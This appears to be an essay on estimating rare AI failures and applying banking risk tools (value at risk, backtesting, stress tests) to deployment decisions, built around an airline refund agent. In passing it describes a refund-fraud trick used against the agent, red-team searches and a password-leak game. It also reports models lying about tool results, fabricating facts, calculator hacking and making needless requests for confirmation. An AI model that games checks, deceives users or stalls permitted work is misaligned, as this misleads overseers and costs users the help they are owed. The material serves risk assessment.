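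Another model then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, the probability for one request rose from about one in a million to 19% in its worst rewording. So a tester who measures one wording very precisely may still know little about the probability for other wordings of the same request.

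Finally, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. If *F* is the share of measured prompts whose elicitation probability is at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds that threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any threshold above the highest measured probability. Estimating the risk beyond that point requires extrapolation, such as the Gumbel-tail method, which can use these better measurements.

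Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so the airline's supplier could do it but the airline probably couldn't. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Agents that take many steps would be harder to measure.

### When the sample holds no dangerous prompts

A line fitted to the riskiest prompts in a sample can only predict the risk from more prompts of the same kinds. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the airline's conversations comes from an organised fraudster. A sample of 3,000 conversations has a 97% chance of containing none, but a year with a million conversations will include about ten. If the sample contains none, its riskiest prompts will come from confused or impatient customers. Their scores may lie on a perfectly straight line, but extending it won't predict the risk from fraudsters.

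Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show mathematically that forecasts tend to be too low in this situation. They also tested the Gumbel-tail method on prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low. At the number of prompts where each model's forecast was worst, the true risk was typically 5 to 246 times higher than forecast. These are worst cases from a very small sample, so they don't contradict the better results from 900 requests, but they do show that the cautious tendency Jones and colleagues found can't be relied on for other prompts and behaviours.

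Changing the curve can correct some errors. If the scores bend away from a straight line, a more flexible curve may fit them better. Forecasts can also be too high, for example when the line continues past a ceiling on the score. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no curve can supply information about a kind of prompt that is absent from the sample.

One remedy is to train the model until its worst cases match the forecast from a small sample. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. In the first attempt on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved but the models' replies collapsed, mostly into asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3. The training needs examples of the dangerous prompts, so it can't help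 with a kind that nobody has thought of.

### Searching for failures

A red-teamer posing as a fraudster, or a program that keeps changing a prompt until the system fails, may find in an afternoon a failure that random sampling would miss for years. This proves that the failure is possible, but not how often customers will cause it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes finding failures, which it calls exploration, from measuring how often they occur, which it calls estimation.

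Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that worked, which readers can easily mistake for a failure rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the number has a clear meaning only for a stated set of attacks, definition of success and way of counting. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time has a success rate of 1% if each attacker gets one try, but 63% against the same model if each gets 100 tries and needs only one success.

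Jones and colleagues describe two ways a search for failures can mislead. It may turn up a string of symbols that no customer would ever type, and engineers then spend weeks on a failure that would never have happened. It may also find nothing because it tried the wrong inputs or stopped too early.

A search that finds nothing can still be good evidence that a model is safe if such searches usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against safe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example with invented numbers. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign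 breaks 90% of both kinds of model, a failed campaign is no evidence of either kind. Testers should therefore try their methods on models already known to be safe or unsafe, although such models may be hard to find for the rarest harms.

### Combining search with a rate

Some methods search for failures and estimate how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and keep the ones that come closest to a failure. They vary these prompts, keep the closest again, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the last group fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

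They used this approach to study excessively long replies in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 runs. The approach requires only the model's replies, so the airline could use it without access to the model's weights. However, the prompts were generated by a mathematical procedure for combining tokens, and the researchers warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

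*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to prompts instead of replies. It concentrates the tests on inputs likely to cause failures and then reweights the results. For models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs, the estimates had a standard error of about 1% of the failure rate.

The rarest events are harder to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched through possible inputs often found none that triggered the event, and so estimated its probability as zero. Another method, which worked on the model's internal activity, avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. For a catastrophic failure,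 underestimating the probability is usually worse than overestimating it.

The airline can also combine the two approaches by hand. Suppose its red-teamers discover that the agent pays out 30% of the time when a customer poses as a travel agent with a cancelled group. The airline then searches 10,000 randomly sampled conversations and finds nobody who has tried this. By the rule of three, at most about 3 conversations in 10,000 involve the trick, so it should cause no more than about 9 wrong refunds in 100,000 conversations. The estimate would become useless once somebody posted the trick online.

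## Using banks' methods for uncertain losses

A bank that lends to 100,000 people knows that some of them will stop paying, but not which ones or why. It can't list every event that might cost it money, just as the airline can't list every trick someone might post online. So the bank estimates how much it might lose, whatever the cause, and chooses how much of that risk to accept. It holds enough capital to survive losses up to that level, and later checks its estimates against what happened.

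Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. A bank that has lent $100, using $92 from depositors and $8 of capital, can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns. The $8 covers losses from any cause, even one nobody foresaw. Holding capital therefore suits an AI system whose scenarios nobody can list, provided somebody can estimate how large the losses might be.

### Measuring a bad week

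Suppose the airline has recorded what its agent's wrong refunds cost in each of 100 weeks (the figures are invented):

| Loss in the week | Number of weeks |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 |
| $3,000 | 25 |
| $8,000 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 3 |
| $50,000 | 1 |
| $400,000 | 1 |

The average loss is $7,250 a week, which the airline can treat as a running cost, like card fees. It also needs a reserve for weeks that are much worse than average, and banks have two standard ways to measure the losses in those weeks.

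Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects, with a set probability, not to exceed over a set period. The airline lost $8,000 or less in 95 of the 100 weeks, so its weekly value at risk is $8,000 at the 95% level. At the 99% level it is $50,000.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of weeks. The airline's five worst weeks cost $510,000 in total, so its expected shortfall at the 95% level is $102,000.

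If the worst week had cost $4 million instead of $400,000, value at risk would be the same at both levels, but the expected shortfall would be $822,000. Value at risk shows where the worst weeks begin but doesn't measure how bad they get. Expected shortfall does, but it depends heavily on a few observations. If the worst week had been an ordinary $1,000 one, the expected shortfall would have been $23,600, and the same agent would have looked four times safer. The Basel standards, the international rules on bank capital, now use expected shortfall to set capital for trading losses, but still use value at risk to check banks' models.

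Neither measure determines how large the airline's reserve should be. A reserve of $50,000 would have fallen short in one week out of 100, and a reserve of $8,000 would have fallen short in five. The choice depends on what happens when the reserve runs out. The airline could probably find another $350,000, but a bank that runs out of capital may fail.

Companies should make this choice early. In a speech on AI, Michael Hsu, then head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, recommended deciding in advance when growth should pause, because competitive pressure makes it very hard to recognise the right moment once it arrives (OCC, 2024).

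### Checking the forecasts

Backtesting means comparing forecasts of risk with what then happened. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made it part of the rules on bank capital. Each trading day, a bank forecasts its value at risk for one day at the 99% level. A day on which it loses more than that is an exception. In 250 trading days, or about a year, a correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

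C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250.

The chance of no exceptions is only 8%, so supervisors who rejected every model with an exception would reject 92% of the correct ones. A more lenient limit would let more bad models through. The Committee found no single limit that kept both errors low, so it divided the results into three zones:

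| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Correct model | Twice the claimed exceptions | Three times the claimed exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A correct model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model that produces exceptions at twice its stated rate stays inside it about 44% of the time. A green result is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is correct, but a red one is strong evidence that it is wrong.

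Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a bank multiplies its model's risk figure by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 to 1.92 in the yellow zone (now called amber), and by 2 in the red zone. A red result makes this part of the capital requirement a third higher than a green one. In the yellow zone, supervisors ask the bank for more information about its model before they act.

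A model that covers losses on 97% of days instead of the claimed 99% has three times as many exceptions as it should. If daily results follow a bell curve, its risk figure is about a fifth too low. Counting exceptions also ignores their size, so a loss that exceeds the forecast by a dollar counts the same as one that exceeds it by a billion dollars.

Banks count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had if they had not traded since the previous evening. The higher count determines the zone. Comparing the two counts helps a bank tell whether its model was wrong or its traders took on new risks during the day.

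### Backtesting an AI forecast

The airline can run the same check on its claim of fewer than 1 wrong refund in 1,000 cancellations. If the claim is true and the airline audits 2,500 real cancellations after release, it should find fewer than 2.5 wrong refunds on average, so the zones and percentages in the table apply almost unchanged. Three wrong refunds would be consistent with the claim, but ten would mean it was almost certainly wrong.

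The airline also gets results much faster than a bank, which has only about 250 a year. With a million cancellations a year, the airline handles 25,000 in nine days. If it audits all of them, it should find about 25 wrong refunds if its forecast is correct, and the Basel method would start the yellow zone at 33. A correct forecast would then leave the green zone about 7% of the time, and a forecast of half the true rate would stay in it less than 1% of the time. The difficulty is the cost of checking 25,000 refunds.

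OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 give a real example. For 100,000 replies, the forecast implied about 198 lies about tool results and the actual rate implies 207, which is well within the green zone. Needless requests for confirmation are also green, at 18 against a forecast of 23. But fabricated facts are far into the red zone, at 322 against a forecast of 127. Calculator hacking is also red, at 35 against a forecast of about 2, with the red zone starting at 8.

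A company that tracks 20 behaviours should expect one or two to leave the green zone by chance, even if every forecast is correct. A forecast based on only a few simulated failures is itself uncertain, so its zones should be wider than these.

Assuming that wrong refunds are independent is a bigger problem. If one person posts a trick and 40 others use it that night, the 40 wrong refunds have one cause. A forecast that ignores shared tricks will look very accurate between such nights. The airline should therefore count separate causes as well as refunds, and it should not treat a quarter of accurate forecasts as evidence that no such night will come.

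### Stress tests

A stress test doesn't require an estimate of how likely such a night is. It checks how an institution would fare in a chosen adverse scenario. In an essay for Microsoft's comparison of eight fields, the law professor Kathryn Judge explains how banks and regulators use these tests (Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*). The regulator usually writes the scenario, such as a deep recession with high unemployment and falling property prices. The bank supplies its data, and the regulator uses a model to calculate how much capital the bank would have left. If that is too little, the bank usually has to build up capital by paying less to its shareholders.

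US regulators ran the first such stress test in early 2009, during a financial crisis. Investors didn't know how much the big banks would lose on mortgages, and many assumed the worst. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, was then at the Treasury and describes the test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Regulators tested 19 institutions against a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected, and published the results for each one. Ten needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital and had six months to get it. Nine raised it from private investors.

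The test was credible partly because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to fill any gap that private investors would not. Judge considers this money critical. Regulators hesitate to reveal that a bank is weak if they can't contain the panic that may follow, so without the money they would have been tempted to choose a milder scenario or hide the results.

Europe's experience fits this explanation. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and found that only seven fell short, by €3.5 billion in total. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. No common European fund was available to recapitalise weak banks. The lack of a fund was not the only weakness, because the supervisors had also assumed that no government would default. The American recovery cannot be credited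 entirely to the stress test either, since the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and supporting the economy in other ways.

Even so, a company testing an AI system should likewise arrange the remedy before it runs the test. Suppose the airline has dismissed its refund staff and announced a launch on 1 June. If testers find a serious fault on 28 May, managers can only cancel the launch or accept the fault, and they will be strongly tempted to accept it. If the airline still has the staff, it can have them handle refunds above $100 and launch the rest on time. Testers can then report the fault without asking anyone to abandon the product.

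### Choosing the scenario

When a stress test affects how much capital a bank must hold, the bank has a reason to prepare for the test instead of for a real crisis. Barr describes how some banks in the late 2010s bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. These were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they would have given little real protection, because they would have become too expensive to renew as a recession approached.

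In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and scenarios for public comment, after banks' trade associations sued over the tests' secrecy. The results determine a binding requirement, so banks reasonably want to know how regulators calculate it. Barr voted against the proposal, comparing it to handing out exam questions in advance. He also pointed to the stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had become formulaic before the crisis and missed the growing danger. AI developers face the same conflict over public benchmarks, because publishing a test lets outsiders check it but also lets developers train for it.

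A single scenario also covers only one kind of trouble. In testimony to Congress, former Federal Reserve analyst Feldberg (2024) recommended that supervisors use several scenarios. Under Barr, the Federal Reserve tried additional ones, including high inflation in a weak economy and the failure of large firms that trade with banks, but it did not use the results to set banks' capital requirements.

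A reverse stress test works backwards from a disaster to the events that could cause it. An essay on stress-test design from the Systemic Risk Centre in London (2026) recommends that supervisors use this method more. The airline could ask how its agent might lose $1 million in one night. If the travel-agent trick works 30% of the time and the average payout is $400, about 8,300 attempts would be enough. The airline doesn't know how likely that is, but it can check whether anything in its systems would stop the agent after the first hundred payouts.

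### When the estimates failed

In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss of even 8 standard deviations would occur less than once in a trillion years. A model that assigns such a tiny probability to moves that happen several days in a row is wrong, however well it fitted the calmer years before.

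Many of the worst losses came from mortgages that banks had pooled and cut into slices. Suppose an investor owns a slice of a pool of 100 mortgages and loses money only if more than 15 borrowers default. Each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the investor has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of losing money. Now suppose that house prices fall in one year out of 20, and that 20% of borrowers default in such a year but only about 4% in others. The average default rate is still 5%, but the investor's chance of losing money is now about 1 in 23. An analyst who had data only from years when house prices didn't fall would have little reason to doubt the 1 in 27,000 figure.

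Classification made the problem worse. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu describes how investors and regulators treated everything with a AAA credit rating as low risk, from company bonds to slices of repackaged mortgage debt. AI testers make the same mistake when they group inputs into one equivalence class but the system responds to those inputs differently.

AI products can also share a cause of failure, as mortgages do. If 40 airlines use agents built on the same model, a trick that empties one airline's refund account may work on the other 39. An insurer that covered all 40 would make the investor's mistake if it treated their losses as independent.

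### The 99.9% models

Banks also lose money to fraud, computer failures, human error and fines. Regulators call the risk of such losses operational risk. These losses resemble AI failures more than falling share prices do. Sands, Liao and Ma (2016), in *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements*, trace regulators' interest in them to 1995, when a rogue trader caused the collapse of Barings Bank. From 2004, the Basel rules encouraged large, complex banks to build their own models of operational losses and hold enough capital to cover them at the 99.9% level, meaning that annual losses should exceed that capital only once in 1,000 years.

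No bank can check an estimate of the total yearly loss it will exceed only once in 1,000 years. If the estimate is correct, 30 years of records have a 97% chance of containing no year above it. If such years really come once in 100 years, the chance is still 74%.

The bank therefore has to extend a curve far beyond its data, and several curves usually fit. Suppose a bank knows that one year in 10 brings losses above $1 million and one year in 100 brings losses above $10 million. A power law through those two points gives a once-in-1,000-years loss of $100 million, while a log-normal curve through them gives $54 million. Extreme value theory does not remove the problem, because its estimate depends on where the analyst decides the tail begins. Mitic notes that banks very often chose a figure close to those of earlier years, which keeps capital stable but has little to do with measuring risk.

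The records also arrive late. In the data that Sands and colleagues used, the median time from the start of an event to its settlement or publication was six years. A statistical model fitted to losses recorded this year therefore partly describes how the bank operated six years ago. An AI developer would have replaced its AI model several times in that time.

The Basel Committee proposed replacing the banks' models with a standard formula in March 2016 and published the final version in December 2017, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. The formula uses the size of a bank's business and, where national regulators choose to include them, its past losses. *Bank capital for operational risk* recommended simpler and more stable methods until people understood these risks better. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced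 with the standardized measurement approach*, wanted to standardise the banks' models rather than abolish them. Sands and colleagues argued, in effect, that neither method gave managers much reason to prevent losses, and warned that two banks with very different risks could face the same capital requirement under the formula.

Sands, a former head of Standard Chartered bank, and his co-authors also objected that the capital was "dead". They estimated that the world's 30 most important banks held about $411 billion against operational risk. But a bank that used this money after a large fraud would fall below its required level of capital, and would probably cut lending to get back above it. They proposed a buffer that a bank could spend after a large loss and rebuild under a plan agreed with its regulator. Similarly, the airline's refund staff aren't a reserve if ordinary work already takes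 up all their time.

### Independent validation, and the gap for generative AI

Regulators also expect banks to manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The main US guidance on this was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until three bank regulators replaced it in April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance describes three parts of model validation: examining the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes (including backtesting), and monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank can't wait, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely until validation is finished.

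It also recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get them fixed. An outside auditor who rescores 200 of the airline's test results may be expert and independent, but the audit will change little if the manager in charge of the launch can ignore it. Under the guidance, banks should also validate models they buy, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret, which is the airline's position with its AI supplier.

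But the guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional model that predicts whether a customer will repay a loan, but not a chatbot that explains the loan to the customer. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks remain responsible for managing the risks of generative AI. The regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

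In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 had left out, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. The framework bases risk on the consequences of a failure and on how much a system can do without a person, rather than on how advanced it is, so a simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, but creates no new requirements for banks.

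Hsu argues that banks can't apply standard validation techniques to generative AI and need specialised evaluations instead. He is right about many techniques, since a chatbot's answer often has no single correct value to compare it with. But a bank can still have people who didn't build the system run the evaluations, and compare the resulting forecasts with what happens in use.

### What an AI reserve can absorb

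Capital can cover a bank's losses because both are money. If a borrower fails to repay $1 million, $1 million of capital fully replaces it. The airline can cover wrong refunds in the same way, but other failures need other kinds of reserve. A recent, tested backup can restore a deleted database, and spare staff can take over when the agent fails. No reserve can make a leaked passport number private again or undo a death.

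Losses from AI products also fall on different people than bank losses do. A bank's owners lose their money first, so they have some reason to set a sensible tolerance, although regulators require more capital than many banks would choose. With an AI product, customers and strangers may bear most of the harm, and a company that compares only its own costs and profits will accept more risk than those people would. Somebody other than the company should set the tolerance for these harms, and may have to state it in deaths or leaked records rather than dollars.

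A bank can estimate many of its ordinary losses from decades of records on loans and markets. AI developers have short records, and a new model may fail in different ways from the old one. For the most severe harms, developers may have no past losses to learn from.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) nevertheless propose a way to estimate such risks. They would trace each scenario from its source to the final harm and estimate the probability and severity at each step. Developers would build these risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with tolerances set in advance. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a research organisation that promotes AI risk management.

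The researchers argue that the capability scores developers publish are inputs to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. A regulator can't work out from a model's hacking test score alone how many hospitals criminals will use the model to attack, because that also depends on how many criminals try, which hospitals they choose, and how well those hospitals defend themselves. Where there are no records, the researchers suggest asking experts for estimates in a structured way, checking how accurate those experts tend to be, and stating the uncertainty openly.

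The airline could estimate the cost of fraud in this way. Suppose it expects 2,000 people a year to try to cheat the agent, 5% of them to find a method that works, and each of those to obtain ten refunds averaging $300. The expected cost is

2,000 × 0.05 × 10 × $300 = $300,000 a year.

If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 9, which gives a range of about $33,000 to $2.7 million. If all four are too low or too high together, the factor is 3⁴, or 81, and the range is about $3,700 to $24 million. The errors could easily be in the same direction, since a popular video about the trick would attract more fraudsters and make each more successful. Touzet and colleagues criticise earlier work for tending to neglect such dependencies.

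The objections to the 99.9% models apply even more strongly here, because the banks had at least some losses to fit their curves to. *Complex op risk models open to high error, study finds* reports that researchers called measuring once-in-1,000-years losses "unrealistic". Touzet and colleagues accept that there is little historical data on AI, that developers don't fully understand their own models, and that laboratory results may not carry over to other settings. If a regulator compared such an estimate with a fixed tolerance, one expert's guess could decide whether a product is approved. The OCC's more modest framework does not require banks to define a separate tolerance for AI risk.

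An unreliable total can still help a company choose between safeguards. If the airline limits each customer to one refund without human approval, the third number falls from ten to one and the expected cost falls by 90%, whatever the other three numbers are. The estimate also shows that this saving would disappear if fraudsters responded by opening ten accounts each.

For the most severe outcomes, Touzet and colleagues want guarantees as well as probabilities, as in the five other industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation. They acknowledge that current AI models are too opaque to provide strong guarantees, and call for research on systems that can be proven safe. A company can already guarantee some limits outside the model. If the airline's payment system caps refunds at $50,000 a night, no trick can make the agent lose more than that, as long as the payment system works.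 The airline has no such limit on the harm that could follow if the agent wrongly tells a passenger that it is safe to fly after surgery.

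## Deciding what to settle before release and what to leave to monitoring

The airline has a launch date, a limited budget and many possible failures to consider, from rude replies to bad medical advice. It has to deal with some of them before launch and can wait to discover others in use. Scholars of risk argued about how to divide such a list decades before AI agents went on sale.

### Anticipation and resilience

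In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. His example, in a passage reprinted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), was a ban on selling certain drugs. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers after they appear, and recovering from them.

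He had already argued for resilience in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He wrote that critics of nuclear power wanted to forbid any trial without a guarantee against error. But people learn by making errors and correcting them, and the steam engine would never have met that standard. Far more harms could happen than have happened, so a society that tries to prevent every possible harm will also have few resources left to respond to a surprise.

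This is the best argument for releasing a product and monitoring it, and it applies to AI because testers can never list every scenario. If the airline spends its whole safety budget on tests for 500 imagined frauds, a customer can still invent another. It would do better to test for 200 and pay somebody to watch the payouts at night.

Wildavsky wanted to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and he warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond. His book still strongly favors resilience. The sociologist James Short (1990) writes in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that it makes a case for anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and also know what to do about it. Late cancellations meet both conditions, since the airline knows they will come and what the agent should charge. But the airline can't predict a trick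 that nobody has invented yet, or know what to do about it.

Short replies that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and says little about who gets which. The airline saves money by launching early, while a passenger suffers from the bad medical advice. Short also doubts that companies' short-term interests lead them to learn from errors as the theory requires, and he warns that some damage may become irreversible.

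Resilience also needs preparation. Short suggests that the extensive monitoring behind much of the improvement in public health might not have existed if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky preferred. Companies and regulators can neglect monitoring once a product is on sale. In the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Sullivan and Craig Deckard discuss medicines, for which required follow-up after approval does not always happen. Craig Deckard attributes this partly to incentives that favour the tests a company must pass to enter the market, and partly to regulators' limited resources.

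### When control is easy but knowledge is scarce

People who prefer to prevent harm face what David Collingridge, in *The social control of technology* (1980), called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't predict its social effects. Later they can see the effects, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

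In the agent's first week, the airline could switch it off and let the refund staff take over. Two years later, the staff have left and customers expect an answer at midnight. If the airline then discovers that the agent has been giving smaller refunds to people who write poor English, it can't simply turn the agent off.

The dilemma is the best argument for acting early, because delay makes every remedy more expensive. But anyone who acts early has to guess which harms will occur, and may guard against the wrong ones. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he looked for errors that can be found and fixed quickly, remedies that cost little to apply, low fixed costs, and several options kept open. He accepted that small, flexible systems give up some economies of scale. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain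 how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions about it.

Collingridge's dilemma also depends on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, which *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* questions. These assumptions fit some AI products better than others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes, even after years of use, although this may hurt its customers. If it publishes the model's weights instead, it loses that ability on the first day, before it has learned anything from use.

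Either way, before the launch, the company has to arrange how it will correct failures, even if it can't predict any of them. The airline needs an off switch, staff who can take over, and records that show which customers a fault affected.

### How much harm a failure does before repair

For failures that people can recover from, simple arithmetic shows how much depends on fast correction:

harm before repair = failure rate × uses per day × days to detect and repair × loss per failure

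If an assistant is used 10 million times a day and has a fault that appears once in a million uses, it fails ten times a day. If the company needs five days to notice and fix the fault, there will be 50 failures. If each one is a wrong refund of $300, the total is $15,000, which a reserve can easily cover.

The formula also shows where testing is worth the effort. A fault that appears once in 1,000 uses would cause 50,000 failures in the same five days, but 3,000 representative tests without a failure are enough to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out the one-in-a-million fault would take 3 million such tests. If the company instead cut the time to detect and repair that fault from five days to twelve hours, it would cause 5 failures rather than 50. Testing can therefore remove common failures with little effort, and faster repair may be an easier way to limit rare ones.

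The company rarely knows the failure rate in advance, but it can put the upper bound from its tests into the formula. The result is a pessimistic limit, not a forecast. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 33,000, which would mean about 1,500 failures in five days.

Assuming a steady rate also underestimates the harm when people copy one another. Suppose a trick works ten times on the first day and the daily number doubles each day after that. It will have worked 310 times after five days and 10,230 times after ten. Doubling the delay from five days to ten therefore multiplies the harm by 33, whereas it would only double the harm from a fault that occurs at a steady rate.

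### Why the formula gives no comfort about a catastrophe

Now suppose that a single failure would be an irreversible catastrophe, such as the release of a deadly new virus. The company can't detect a failure until it has happened, and the formula counts only the failures that come after the first. It would therefore give a harm of zero if the company could detect and repair the fault instantly. Leaving out the first failure hardly matters when 50 more follow, but here that failure is the whole loss. At ten failures a day, it would come after 2.4 hours on average.

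A much lower rate does not remove the problem. If the catastrophe occurs once in 10 billion uses and the system is used 10 million times a day, the expected number in any five days is 0.005, but the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. The company would need 30 billion tests without a catastrophe to support a claim that the rate is that low.

Neither a long run of clean tests nor fast repair can make such a risk acceptable. The company needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the necessary ability even when experts try hard to draw it out. If the model has the ability, something else must stop people from using it. That barrier can fail too, so the company has to test it and decide what to do if it breaks.

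### A rule for sorting failures

The formula can help us decide what to ask about each failure. The loss per failure depends on how severe it is, and how fast it spreads determines whether the failure rate will stay the same. How long it takes to detect depends on how visible it is, and how long it takes to repair depends on who can stop it. Whether the failure can be reversed determines whether it makes sense to add up the losses.

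When deciding what to settle before release, the difficulty of noticing a failure can outweigh every other factor. If users report only 1 failure in 100, about 100 failures will happen on average before the first report, however many people use the product.

A company can then sort its list in this order:

1. If one failure could cause severe harm that nobody can undo, deal with it before release. Remove the ability, put a limit outside the model, or withhold the product.
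2. For every other failure, estimate the harm before repair at full use. Assume a long delay if the failure is hard to see or if another company has to fix it, and a rising rate if people can copy it.
3. If the result is more than the people who would bear the loss should have to accept, reduce it before release with more testing, a limit or a smaller launch.
4. Leave the rest to monitoring, with the means of repair already in place.

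For the airline, the results might look like this:

| Failure | Can anyone undo it? | Can it spread? | Would the airline notice? | Who can stop it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | Mostly | No | Yes, from complaints | Airline | Monitor |
| Occasional wrong refund | Yes, with money | Slowly | Yes, in an audit | Airline | Test for common cases, then monitor |
| Refund trick posted online | Yes, with money | Within hours | Yes, if someone watches payouts | Airline | Set a nightly cap before release, then monitor |
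| Leaked passport number | No | With every copy | Often not | Nobody, once others have it | Keep passport data away from the agent |
| Wrong advice on flying after surgery | Perhaps not | If the error is systematic | Rarely | Airline or a doctor | Send such questions to a person |

The instruction to deal with severe, irreversible harm first could forbid almost everything if a company applied it without judgement. Any car can kill someone, and so can an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Requiring proof against every conceivable death would be the "trial without error" that Wildavsky attacked. A company can also deal with a risk before release by showing an estimate of it to someone entitled to accept it, such as a regulator, and getting their agreement.

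OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a real sorting rule for the most extreme harms. OpenAI prepares safeguards in advance for an AI capability that meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- Testers can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
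- People could not already cause that harm, in the same way and at the same scale, with tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

The last criterion combines speed with reversibility, so it closely matches the reasons for not waiting. The measurability criterion is more awkward because a severe danger that nobody can yet measure, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, goes into a separate research category, even though monitoring may not reveal it either. The severity threshold is also very high, and OpenAI relies on other safety work for lesser harms.

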